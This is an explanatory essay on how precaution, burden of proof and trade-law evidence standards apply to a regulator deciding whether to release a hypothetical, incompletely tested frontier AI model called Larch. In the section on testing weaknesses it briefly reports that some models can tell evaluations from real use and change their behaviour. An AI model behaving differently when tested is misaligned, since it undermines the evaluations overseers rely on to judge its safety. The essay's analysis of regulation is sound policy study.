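# Precaution and acceptable risk in deciding whether to release untested AI systems

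## What a regulator has to decide when testing is incomplete

In technology regulation, precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will occur. An acceptable risk is a level of risk that a responsible body, using stated criteria, has decided people may run. Regulators developed both ideas in older fields such as chemicals, food, medicines, nuclear power and aviation. The ideas now matter for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because a developer can finish such a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and somebody must then decide whether to release it. Holding it back also has disadvantages. In *Precaution*, a review of the idea for environmental policy, Peterson (2006) points out that doing nothing is itself a decision.

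In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a frontier model, Larch, and wants to release it to the public in three weeks. Testers spent six weeks on Larch's ability to break into computer networks, and it scored below the level at which the company's own policy requires extra protection. They spent four days on biology, and Larch passed. It answered questions about growing dangerous viruses better than the company's previous model did, with some errors that a beginner might not notice. Nobody tested how beginners would do at laboratory work with Larch's help, because such a trial takes months. After the tests, the company connected Larch to the web and trained it further to use software tools. Customers will also be able to run thousands of copies together for weeks, and no accepted test covers that.

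The regulator asks three outside experts about the biology. One thinks Larch could help a determined amateur get a good part of the way to building a weapon. Another thinks it adds little to what textbooks and models already on sale provide. The third thinks four days of testing is not enough to determine which of them is right. Hospitals and software firms are waiting for the model. The regulator may approve the release, approve it with conditions, postpone it or refuse it.

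### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

Larch went through capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Evaluators may set exam questions, give the model a practice network to attack, or compare how well people do a task with and without its help. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review commissioned by the British government, recommends using such evaluations alongside other methods. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the other methods include threat modelling (working out where a system is vulnerable) and incident reporting.

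A test score means little without a threshold to compare it to. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. Larch's developer might have set one at the ability to guide a person with basic training through making a known pathogen. A model below that threshold may still be somewhat dangerous, but the developer's own policy doesn't require extra protection for it.

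Safeguards make harm less likely or less severe once a model has a dangerous ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by where they apply: the training data, the model, the system around it and the wider ecosystem. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter between the model and its users. The danger that remains is called the residual risk. A model above a threshold can therefore be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough. If testers wrongly place a model below the threshold, it may be released with no additional safeguards, which can do more damage than correctly finding that it is above.

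### Four ways to be untested

Critics of Larch's release could fairly call it untested, and they could mean four different things.

No test exists for thousands of copies of the system working together, so the regulator cannot order the company to run one. A three-month delay would not produce a result unless somebody used the time to invent a method. A method does exist for the beginners' trial, which nobody has run, so the regulator can weigh roughly how long that delay would last and what it would cost.

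The weakness of the four-day biology test is easier to overlook, because the file records a pass. The test was too short, and the testers may have made too little effort to draw out what Larch can do. A longer test can also be weak. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an AAP press release on the same expert review, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. For the present decision, it is enough to know that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is no harm, an old warning that Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science advice, repeated in *Nature* in 2010.

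Finally, a sound test can go out of date. The network tests covered Larch before it had web access and the extra training in tools. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompting, its tools and the other systems it works with. A test can also go out of date when the model stays the same but its use changes. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so some uses fall outside the tests from the start.

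### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a bottle of acid or a model's knowledge of how to grow a virus. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Acid in a locked cupboard is the same hazard as acid on a kitchen table, but a smaller risk. Likewise, Larch is a smaller risk if only two hundred vetted laboratories can use it than if everyone can. Ziosi and colleagues take this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. They prefer it to the one in the general standard ISO 31000, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad.

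The definition needs a probability, and often nobody has one. The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921 between uncertainty that people can measure, which he called risk proper, and uncertainty that they cannot. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of a century of hazards that regulators met too late, uses "risk" in this narrower sense and attaches dates to each state of knowledge:

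| State of knowledge | What people know | The agency's example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The harm and its probability | Asbestos and respiratory disease, from 1965 |
| Uncertainty | The harm, but not its probability | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 |
| Ignorance | Neither | CFCs and the ozone layer, before 1974 |

Asbestos also appears under ignorance for the years before 1959, when the dust was just as deadly but its link to the cancer mesothelioma was unknown.

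Larch's help with viruses is a case of uncertainty, because people can describe the harm but can't say how likely it is. What thousands of copies might do together is closer to ignorance. Real cases seldom fit one category exactly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the philosopher Daniel Steel's argument that decision-makers usually have some vague sense of how likely the outcomes are, though not enough for a meaningful number. After four days of testing, the regulator is in about that position.

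People disagree about whether anyone has a duty to take precautions against ignorance. The European Environment Agency reserves the plain word "precaution" for this state. It recommends long-term monitoring, a diversity of technologies, and attention to properties, such as a chemical's persistence in the environment, that may predict harms nobody has yet seen. Rippe and Willemsen (2018), in *The Idea of Precaution*, an ethical study of gene editing, hold that even on a broad everyday understanding of precaution, nobody has a duty to guard against harms of which there is no sign. The two positions are closer than they look, because the agency mostly recommends general watchfulness, not bans on particular products. For Larch, ignorance about the copies is a decent argument for monitoring and a gradual release but a poor one for refusal, since it would count equally against almost any new model.

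The experts may also disagree about biology because they frame the problem differently, including which question they ask. Stirling calls this kind of disagreement "ambiguity". "Is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" can have different answers on the same facts, and the expert who compares Larch with textbooks is answering the second. More data will not necessarily resolve such a disagreement. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of risk assessment. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude, although many of the studies reported very small ranges of uncertainty or none.

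### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The evidence may never settle whether a system is too dangerous, so the decision depends heavily on the burden and standard of proof. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the regulator makes a finding. Suppose the regulator hears everyone and puts the chance that Larch is too dangerous at 30 percent. The evidence is the same in every row below.

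| Who must prove what | Required confidence | Outcome for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, that Larch is too dangerous | More than 95% | Release |
| The regulator, that Larch is too dangerous | More than 10% | Restriction |
| The company, that Larch is safe enough | More than 95% | Restriction |
| The company, that Larch is safe enough | More than 50% | Release |

When the required confidence is 95 percent, moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the company can reverse the outcome, and so can changing the standard while leaving the burden where it is. If *p* is the probability that the model is too dangerous and *s* is the required confidence, a regulator who carries the burden restricts the model when *p* is greater than *s*. If the company carries it, the regulator restricts the model unless 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. For any standard of one half or more, the two rules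 disagree when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At 95 percent, that range runs from 5 to 95 percent and includes nearly every case worth arguing about. At 50 percent, the rules disagree only when *p* is exactly one half.

"The developer must prove safety" is an incomplete rule because it doesn't say how strong the proof must be, and it can be a lenient one. A regulator who can block a release on a 10 percent suspicion of harm is stricter than one who makes the company show that its model is more likely safe than not. Rippe and Willemsen specify both who must provide the proof and how strong it must be. They require those whose actions give rise to the fear to show that serious damage is extremely improbable or scientifically absurd, a test Larch would fail badly.

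The percentages are a simplification. Legal standards are mostly verbal, and under real uncertainty nobody can justify choosing 30 percent over 10 or 60. The European Environment Agency describes a scale of levels of proof running from "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's phrase, to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. It calls the choice of level a key political decision because it affects who bears the consequences if the regulator is wrong. It says the right level depends on the size and nature of the harm, the claimed benefits, the available alternatives and the consequences of error in either direction. Science can inform each of these factors without settling which level of proof to require.

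### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for such cases. In its general form, it is that lack of scientific certainty does not by itself forbid action against a serious possible harm or excuse inaction. Peterson traces it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the early 1970s and finds the first explicit international reference in a 1987 conference on the North Sea. Until then, governments had rejected pollution controls there because they lacked definitive proof, even as evidence of damage accumulated.

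The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is weak. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as its reason for postponing cost-effective preventive measures. This rules out only one argument for delay. A government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and, as Peterson reads such formulas, the burden generally stays with those who want action. "Cost-effective" is also a modest condition, since it requires only that a measure reach its goal as cheaply as possible, and even the cheapest measure may cost more than the goal is worth.

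The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, in the United States, in January 1998. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious. Whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic, include those whom the activity may affect, and examine all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

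Both texts concern health or the environment, so they apply to an AI model only by analogy. A regulator following Rio could not approve Larch merely because nobody had proved the danger. It could restrict the model, or allow its release if it judged the benefits large or the available restrictions poor. A regulator following Wingspread would have to take some precaution, and the company would have to make the case for safety.

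The Wingspread statement leaves open how good a case for safety proponents must make. Peterson objects that nobody can definitively prove safety, even for products with no plausible hazard, so a demand for proof of no harm would mean that the public accepts no risk whatever the benefit. This is a serious objection to reversing the burden of proof under an absolute standard, but a much weaker one if the standard is reasonable, and Peterson grants that a standard such as "reasonable certainty" can soften the effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the absolute reading as a common misconception, because proponents have to show safety only up to some threshold, and the dispute is over where to set it. The "precautionary measures" can also be milder than a ban. For Larch, they could be a month's delay or a release with the biology answers switched off.

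### What any decision has to settle

The economist Alan Randall, whose proposal the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, wrote the precautionary principle as a formula with blanks: if there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*, the regulator should use a remedy more potent than *R*. He adds that a good remedy both protects people and produces evidence, and that the more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less a regulator should need before using it. Opening Larch only to a few hundred vetted users while the beginners' trial runs would be such a remedy. It would also be a provisional measure, which is a restriction that a regulator imposes on the basis of incomplete evidence, with a duty to gather more evidence and review the restriction.

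The formula leaves the blanks for somebody to fill, and it is silent on some matters that Larch's regulator cannot avoid. Before the three weeks are up, the regulator needs an answer to each of these questions:

- What triggers action? One expert's worry about viruses may be enough, or the regulator may want a test result behind it.
- Who carries the burden of proof, and to what standard?
- What would each error cost? A false alarm keeps a safe enough model from hospitals; a missed danger puts a weapons adviser on sale, perhaps irreversibly.
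- What level of risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place, and does the benefit of the model count towards it?
- Which evidence counts, given a four-day test, a trial that nobody ran and a model that has changed since its evaluation?
- Who decides: the company, the regulator, the experts, or a body answerable to the people who would bear the harm?

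## How much evidence of danger justifies a ban in trade and health law

Trade law addresses in detail what evidence justifies a restriction, because governments have been suing one another over it for three decades. A country that bans foreign apples or hormone-treated beef may be protecting its orchards and consumers, or it may be shielding its farmers from competition, as exporters usually suspect. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties, appoints a panel to hear such disputes. Until 2019, its Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law.

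Health disputes in trade law fall under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, in force since 1995. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants. The agreement covers pests, diseases and harmful substances in food, so it does not apply to an AI model such as Larch. But its adjudicators have had to decide what a regulator may do when evidence is weak, an expert opinion is contested or nobody has run a test, and Larch's regulator faces the same problems.

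### What the SPS Agreement requires

Each government chooses its own level of protection, even a very high one, but the agreement limits how it can achieve that level. Under Article 2.2, as reprinted by the FAO, the United Nations food agency, a government may apply a measure only to the extent needed for protection, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence".

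In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body held that for evidence to be "sufficient", there must be a "rational or objective relationship" between the measure and the evidence. Adjudicators judge that relationship case by case rather than by a set percentage, and they consider the characteristics of the measure and the quality and quantity of the evidence. Evidence too weak to support a ban could therefore presumably still justify a warning label.

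Article 5.1 adds a procedural duty for the government to base its measure on a risk assessment, which the agreement defines differently for different dangers. For a pest or plant disease, the assessor evaluates the likelihood that it will enter the country and spread, and the damage it would do. For a substance in food, the assessor evaluates the "potential" for harm to health, which the Appellate Body has read as a possibility, a lower bar than a probability. The government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international body.

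Article 5.7 allows provisional measures where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Appellate Body calls this a qualified exemption from the main duty in Article 2.2. It warned that if adjudicators read that duty too loosely, Article 5.7 would have no meaning because nobody would need the exemption.

A regulator applying this scheme to Larch would first ask whether there is enough evidence to assess the biology risk. If so, the regulator would have to assess that risk and could restrict the model only in a way that fits the result. If not, it could restrict the model provisionally while somebody ran the missing trial.

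### Theoretical risks and minority opinions

The first major dispute concerned beef. From the 1980s the European Union (called the European Communities in WTO cases of the period) banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, three naturally occurring and three synthetic. The United States and Canada complained in 1996, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), or *EC – Hormones*. The Union lost because it had no risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban.

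The Union had argued that the precautionary principle was a rule of international law and that adjudicators should interpret Article 5.1 accordingly. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was such a rule. It found the principle reflected in the agreement's preamble, in Article 3.3 (which lets a government exceed international standards) and in Article 5.7. But it said, and repeated in 1999, that the negotiators had not made precaution an excuse for breaking the agreement's specific duties. They had attached conditions to precaution, and a government that could plead the general principle would escape them. The Union had not relied on Article 5.7 because it did not regard its ban as provisional.

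Precaution still had a role in weighing the evidence. The Appellate Body said that a panel should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where damage to health could be irreversible. That is a reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence of a grave danger, but a government still needs a risk assessment.

The Appellate Body also excluded purely theoretical risk, the doubt that remains about every product because science can never prove it completely safe. Peterson objects to demanding proof of no harm for a similar reason.

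The Appellate Body set no minimum probability. It corrected the panel for seeming to require a risk of a certain size, and it accepted risk assessments in words as well as in numbers. Assessors may also consider how people behave outside the laboratory. The Union feared that farmers would inject the wrong doses or ignore the rules. The Appellate Body agreed that a government may take such misuse into account, but found that the Union had not assessed how likely it was.

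The risk that Larch will help a terrorist is theoretical in this sense if the only argument for it is that nobody can rule it out, because the same is true of a library. The evidence that Larch answers questions about growing viruses better than its predecessor, though with errors that beginners might miss, points to a specific way it could do harm. That evidence would carry some weight even if the risk were not quantified, and more if somebody had studied what beginners do with the answers.

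According to a summary of the *EC – Hormones* ruling at the University of Reading, the Appellate Body held that governments may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected scientists". It rejected the panel's position that a risk assessment had to match the prevailing scientific view. The case for listening to a minority of scientists is strongest where the danger threatens life and appears imminent.

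The Union had such a minority opinion and still lost. George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, estimated that one in a million women might develop breast cancer from eating meat from hormone-treated animals, even if farmers used the hormones as prescribed. The Appellate Body did not doubt his competence but objected that his estimate did not come from studies he had carried out or supervised on hormone residues in meat. It contrasted the estimate with studies that had examined those residues and found them safe. It also discounted general research on hormones and cancer because that research had not examined the particular danger at issue.

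A minority opinion can support a ban if it comes from a qualified person and addresses the specific product and how it could cause harm. One of Larch's three experts believes the model could help an amateur get much of the way to building a weapon. Under this test, the regulator would ask whether that expert had examined Larch itself, or people using it. A general belief that language models make biology more dangerous would not be enough.

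The European Union kept the ban and commissioned more research. As TheCattleSite's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* reports, it banned oestradiol-17β permanently on evidence that it causes cancer and damages genes. It restricted the other five hormones provisionally, citing the precautionary principle, because the available knowledge suggested harm but did not allow an accurate estimate of the risk. The agreement had offered a similar structure from the start.

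### The four conditions for a provisional ban

Japan found the exemption hard to meet. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest that did not live there, it banned eight kinds of fruit and nuts from countries that had the moth unless exporters showed that fumigation killed it. Exporters had to show this separately for each variety, so proving a treatment on one kind of apple did not allow them to sell another. The United States filed its complaint in April 1997, according to a summary of the WTO's *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products*.

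Japan's evidence was weak. A few experiments had found that the dose needed to kill half the insects differed between varieties, but many others had found no difference. Dr Ducom, one of the experts advising the panel, observed that whenever a difference had appeared, a confirmatory test had still shown the treatment to be effective enough. He also criticised the Americans for assuming that one treatment would work for every variety, including those that growers had yet to develop. He thought this no more scientific than Japan's opposite assumption, and compared such extrapolation to intuition. He regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to find out.

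The panel found no sufficient evidence for testing each variety of apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts. Japan then argued that its rule was a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The WTO's Appellate Body divided that article into four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information available.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
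4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet all four conditions. Japan argued unsuccessfully that meeting the first two was enough. It had collected information, but none of it addressed whether a fruit's variety changes how well the treatment works. It also had not reviewed its rule in time. The duty to review had existed only since January 1995, but that was long enough because the panel had found the missing information relatively easy to collect. A government with a harder scientific problem would get more time.

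Under the third condition, the research has to address the question on which the measure depends. A regulator who held back Larch's biology answers while the company ran more written exams would fail this condition, because the doubt is about laboratory work by beginners. But the condition only requires a government to seek the evidence, so one whose honest research produces no clear answer has not broken it.

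The United States did not win every point, because the lack of research that hurt Japan's defense of its rule also hurt the American proposal for a milder one. The United States had proposed testing each product once instead of testing each variety. Under Article 5.6, a government may not use a measure if a significantly less restrictive one is reasonably available and gives the same protection. The panel was not convinced that the American alternative would protect Japan well enough, and the Appellate Body let that finding stand.

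### Insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty

In 1999, neither the panel nor the Appellate Body needed to decide when evidence is insufficient. They had to in *Japan – Apples*, a dispute over Japan's attempt to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan accepted American apples only from orchards that were free of the disease, surrounded by a 500-metre disease-free buffer zone, and inspected at least three times a year. The United States argued that mature apples without symptoms, the only kind it normally exported, do not spread the disease to new places.

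The panel agreed that apples were unlikely to spread fire blight and found Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" to the risk. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the finding. It rejected Japan's argument that the panel should have given precedence to Japan's more cautious reading of the science, because panels must assess the facts objectively. It also rejected the idea that the United States had to disprove every possible route of infection, even theoretical ones.

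Japan again fell back on Article 5.7, pointing out that scientists had tried several times to trace how the bacteria cross oceans and still did not know. The panel answered that researchers and growers had built up evidence about fire blight over 200 years, much of it of high quality, including evidence on the specific questions Japan raised. The Appellate Body agreed with the result and held that evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, in either quantitative or qualitative terms. It added that scientific uncertainty and insufficient evidence are not interchangeable.

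People who know a great deal about a subject but are uncertain about parts of it can still do a risk assessment that includes the uncertainty, and the government must act on the findings. Evidence is insufficient only when a risk assessment cannot be done properly. Even many studies may be insufficient if their results are unreliable or inconclusive.

For Larch, this distinction separates two similar disagreements. At present, the third expert says that four days of testing cannot show which colleague is right, so the evidence is insufficient. If the company instead ran the beginners' trial with several hundred people, and the experts then disagreed about whether a modest improvement in the results matters, the regulator would be uncertain but would have enough evidence to assess the risk. It could no longer use a provisional ban, but it might be able to impose a permanent restriction if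 the assessment supported one.

A drawback of the rule is that a government facing an old, well-studied hazard cannot base a provisional ban on an unresolved gap in the evidence, even if that gap is what worries it. Japan was in roughly that position. The rule also depends on test results staying valid. If an AI model changes every few months, or behaves differently during testing, evidence that was sufficient in March may be insufficient by June. In its later *Continued Suspension* ruling on hormones, the Appellate Body accepted that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient.

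### Delay in place of a decision

A regulator who lacks the evidence for a ban may be tempted not to decide. Between June 1999 and August 2003, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops or foods. No law banned them, but a group of member states had announced that they would block approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and traceability, and applications stalled. Six member states also banned particular products that the Union had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO, and a panel ruled on the dispute, *EC – Biotech*, in September 2006.

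The panel found that the Union had run a de facto general moratorium. The panel saw this as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, rather than a disguised ban that needed a risk assessment, because in its view Articles 2.2 and 5.1 apply to substantive measures. The Union lost under Annex C, which obliges governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

The panel read a delay as undue if there is no good reason for it, and held that its length alone does not decide the question. The Union argued that the science was still developing and that a cautious regulator should wait. The panel replied that a cautious regulator can still decide. It can refuse, approve for a limited time, approve with conditions, or take a provisional measure under Article 5.7 if the evidence is insufficient. The panel also rejected waiting for better legislation as a reason for delay.

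The six national governments failed under the reasoning in *Japan – Apples*. The Union's own scientific committees had assessed the banned products and found no evidence of unusual danger, so the evidence was sufficient for an adequate assessment and Article 5.7 did not apply. The governments could still have relied on a different assessment, including one based on a minority view, but they had none that supported their bans. This gives the first official assessment a lot of weight, because a country that thinks it was careless cannot justify a ban on that belief alone.

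The panel would recognise the beginners' trial as a reason to postpone Larch's release for three months while the trial runs. If the release were postponed indefinitely because "AI is moving fast", no finding would ever end the delay, and the moratorium failed because it had the same defect.

### Mexico's corn

A recent dispute outside the WTO tested these ideas. In February 2023 Mexico's president banned genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas by decree and ordered officials to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States challenged the decree under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), whose chapter on health measures closely follows the SPS Agreement. A panel issued its final report on December 20, 2024. The United States won all seven of its claims, according to *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech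 Corn Dispute*, a statement by the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative.

Mexico had a plausible scientific concern. Mexicans eat far more corn than Americans do, much of it lightly processed, so a foreign safety assessment might underestimate their exposure. Mexico also worried about residues of the weedkiller glyphosate and about engineered genes reaching its native corn varieties. It submitted many studies, but the panel held that they were not a risk assessment, because Mexico had gathered evidence of possible hazards without working out the risk to its consumers as the treaty requires. The panel accepted that the concerns were sincere and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper assessment.

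The reasoning in the case is close to that in *EC – Hormones*, decided a quarter of a century earlier. A country that explains why existing assessments might not fit its own population has given a reason to do a new assessment, but it still has to do one. An AI regulator who objects that a developer tested Larch only on expert users would be making Mexico's argument, which is a good reason to order another test.

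Mexico declared the disputed measures void in February 2025. A month later it amended its constitution to prohibit planting genetically engineered corn, but not importing it. The size of the corn trade helps explain why the United States litigated. According to USTR, American farmers sold Mexico $5.6 billion of corn in 2024, more than they sold to any other country.

### The European Union's version

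After the Union lost the hormones case, its executive, the European Commission, published the *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* in February 2000. The Commission wanted to show trading partners that precaution was a disciplined method, and to show the Union's own governments that it did not justify bans based on a hunch.

Officials begin with a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, which identifies a potential harm and says how uncertain it is. They may then decide that the situation calls for action. The Commission described that decision as political, because it depends on the level of risk that society will accept. It listed principles for any measure that follows:

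- Proportionality: the measure should match the chosen level of protection. Zero risk is rarely attainable. A total ban may go too far, though sometimes it is the only adequate response.
- Non-discrimination and consistency: similar cases call for similar measures. Restricting Larch while leaving equally capable models on sale would need an explanation.
- Costs and benefits: officials should compare acting with not acting, over the short and the long term. They need not reduce everything to money, and health takes precedence over economic considerations.
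- Review: the measure stays provisional until better data arrive, and somebody has responsibility for producing the data.

The Commission's last principle differs from the four conditions in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* on who must seek the missing information. Under Article 5.7 the government must do so, but the Commission thought that officials could in some cases require the producer to do it.

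In 2002 the European Union wrote a version of the precautionary principle into its food law. Under Article 7 of the General Food Law (Regulation 178/2002), officials may adopt provisional measures when they have assessed the available information and identified a possible harm to health "but scientific uncertainty persists". These measures apply while officials wait for a more comprehensive assessment. They must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires, and officials must review them within a reasonable time.

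The word "uncertainty" matters because the Appellate Body said that uncertainty does not trigger Article 5.7. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed precautionary restrictions where studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise and real harm remains likely if the risk materialises, for example in *Queisser Pharma* (2017), a case about amino acids in food supplements. Like the Appellate Body, the Court does not accept a purely hypothetical risk, and EU judges had already rejected that basis in *Pfizer Animal Health*, a case about antibiotics in animal feed.

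| | SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | EU General Food Law, Article 7, with the 2000 Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence does not allow an adequate risk assessment | Officials find a possible harm, and scientific uncertainty persists |
| Basis | Available pertinent information | An assessment of the available information |
| Limit on the measure | No more trade-restrictive than required (Article 5.6) | Proportionate, and no more trade-restrictive than required |
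| Costs and benefits | Not one of the four conditions | Officials compare acting with not acting |
| Who finds the missing evidence | The government that restricts | The authorities, or the producer if they assign it the task |
| Review | Within a reasonable time | Within a reasonable time, depending on the risk and the missing information |

On the current facts, the regulator could restrict Larch provisionally under either test. The tests would lead to different outcomes if, after the beginners' trial, experts still disagreed over a result that everybody considered reliable. The European test could allow a provisional restriction to continue while the uncertainty persisted, but the SPS test would require the regulator to base the restriction on a completed assessment or drop it. The European test suits a field where doubts remain after research, but it is also easier to exploit for a regulator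 who never wants to decide.

### Whether trade law reaches AI rules

No AI restriction can fall under the SPS Agreement, so a government that challenged one at the WTO would have to rely on another treaty. The most likely one for physical goods is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers mandatory rules about product characteristics. The European Union notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee in 2021, which suggests it thought the agreement might apply.

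Trade rules for goods would apply most clearly to a robot or a medical device with a model inside. Customers reach most frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a government owes market access only in sectors that it has listed. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body found that the United States had unintentionally opened its market to foreign gambling services, and that a ban on supplying them online amounted to a quota of zero. A government that banned a foreign model could face the same argument, although it could invoke exceptions for public order, health and security.

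The TBT Agreement has no exemption like Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, but a regulator who has to act early doesn't need one, because the TBT Agreement does not forbid a government to maintain a rule without sufficient scientific evidence. Under its Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security, taking into account the risks of not fulfilling it. Adjudicators consider scientific and technical information, among other things, when judging those risks.

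The outcome of a challenge to an AI restriction would therefore depend on whether the restriction is necessary. Adjudicators would ask how much it contributes to safety, how much trade it blocks and how grave the consequences would be without it. They would usually compare it with a milder alternative proposed by the complaining country. Thin evidence would make it harder for the regulator to show that the restriction contributes much to safety, but the severity of a biological attack would help it show that the consequences would be grave. Allowing only vetted laboratories to use Larch would be easier to defend than banning it altogether, because the regulator could show that it had used the milder option.

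An AI rule does not violate the TBT Agreement merely because the government failed to commission research, as Japan did. But the agreement also has no list of four conditions that a government can meet to be confident its early restriction is lawful. The closest it comes to a review clause is Article 2.3, which requires a government to drop a regulation if changed circumstances have removed the reason for it or made a less restrictive rule sufficient.

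In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban under the health exception in the general treaty on trade in goods. It said that a government need not put a number on the risk and may rely on a respected minority opinion, as in *EC – Hormones*. The ruling is of limited help to an AI regulator, because asbestos had been proven to be deadly and France did not need a minority opinion to show it.

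Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals because the United States blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore often stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration in place of these appeals in disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

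### The claim that states must already act

Trade law sets out when governments may restrict a product. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law goes further and already requires states to regulate AI, because AI could cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, binding on states without a specific treaty. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, which requires a state to take positive steps to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. Experts disagree on the probability of extinction from AI, but they generally accept that it is above zero, and the harm would be total and irreversible. From these points, Druzin and colleagues conclude that scientific uncertainty cannot excuse a state for doing nothing.

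The argument has some judicial support. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. If a government's scientific advisers warned that a model could help kill thousands of people, the government would struggle to call the threat unforeseeable.

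The argument's first step is its weakest. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the exact contours of the precautionary principle. The Appellate Body avoided ruling on the principle's status in *EC – Hormones*, and the *EC – Biotech* panel did the same eight years later, noting that the debate continued. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a river pollution dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Most of the texts and rulings behind the principle also concern the environment, where states accepted it by signing agreements. AI has few comparable texts, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to precaution in a recital.

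A probability above zero is also a poor basis for a ban, since it amounts to the theoretical risk that the Appellate Body refused to count. The article cites better evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could bring about a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But they agreed only that such a catastrophe was plausible, so their answers do not show how probable it is. The argument would be stronger if it identified particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the evidence for each.

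Even if states have this duty to act, it doesn't specify what they must do. A state could claim to satisfy it with a reporting rule, a licensing system or a ban, and a court couldn't use the principle to decide which of these was enough. If the argument is right, Larch's regulator could not lawfully ignore the biology results, but it would still have to choose between releasing the model with conditions and holding it back.

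## Who must prove safety before an untested product is sold

The law usually decides in advance who has the burden of proof, by setting a default for whether a company may sell a product while nobody knows if it is dangerous. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and medical devices have chosen very different defaults.

| Default | Working system | If nobody produces evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agency must prove danger | US limits on toxic substances at work | Exposure continues |
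| The company gives notice and the agency screens | US law on new chemicals | The agency must restrict the chemical |
| The company must submit data | The EU's REACH regulation | No sale |
| The company must prove safety and effectiveness | US drugs and high-risk medical devices | No sale |
| The company must show similarity to a product on sale | Most other US devices that need review | Sale, if the comparison holds |

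### Benzene and the burden on the agency

Benzene is an ingredient of motor fuel and many solvents, and workers who breathe a lot of it are more likely to get leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not found that anyone had developed leukaemia at the old level. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no level was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

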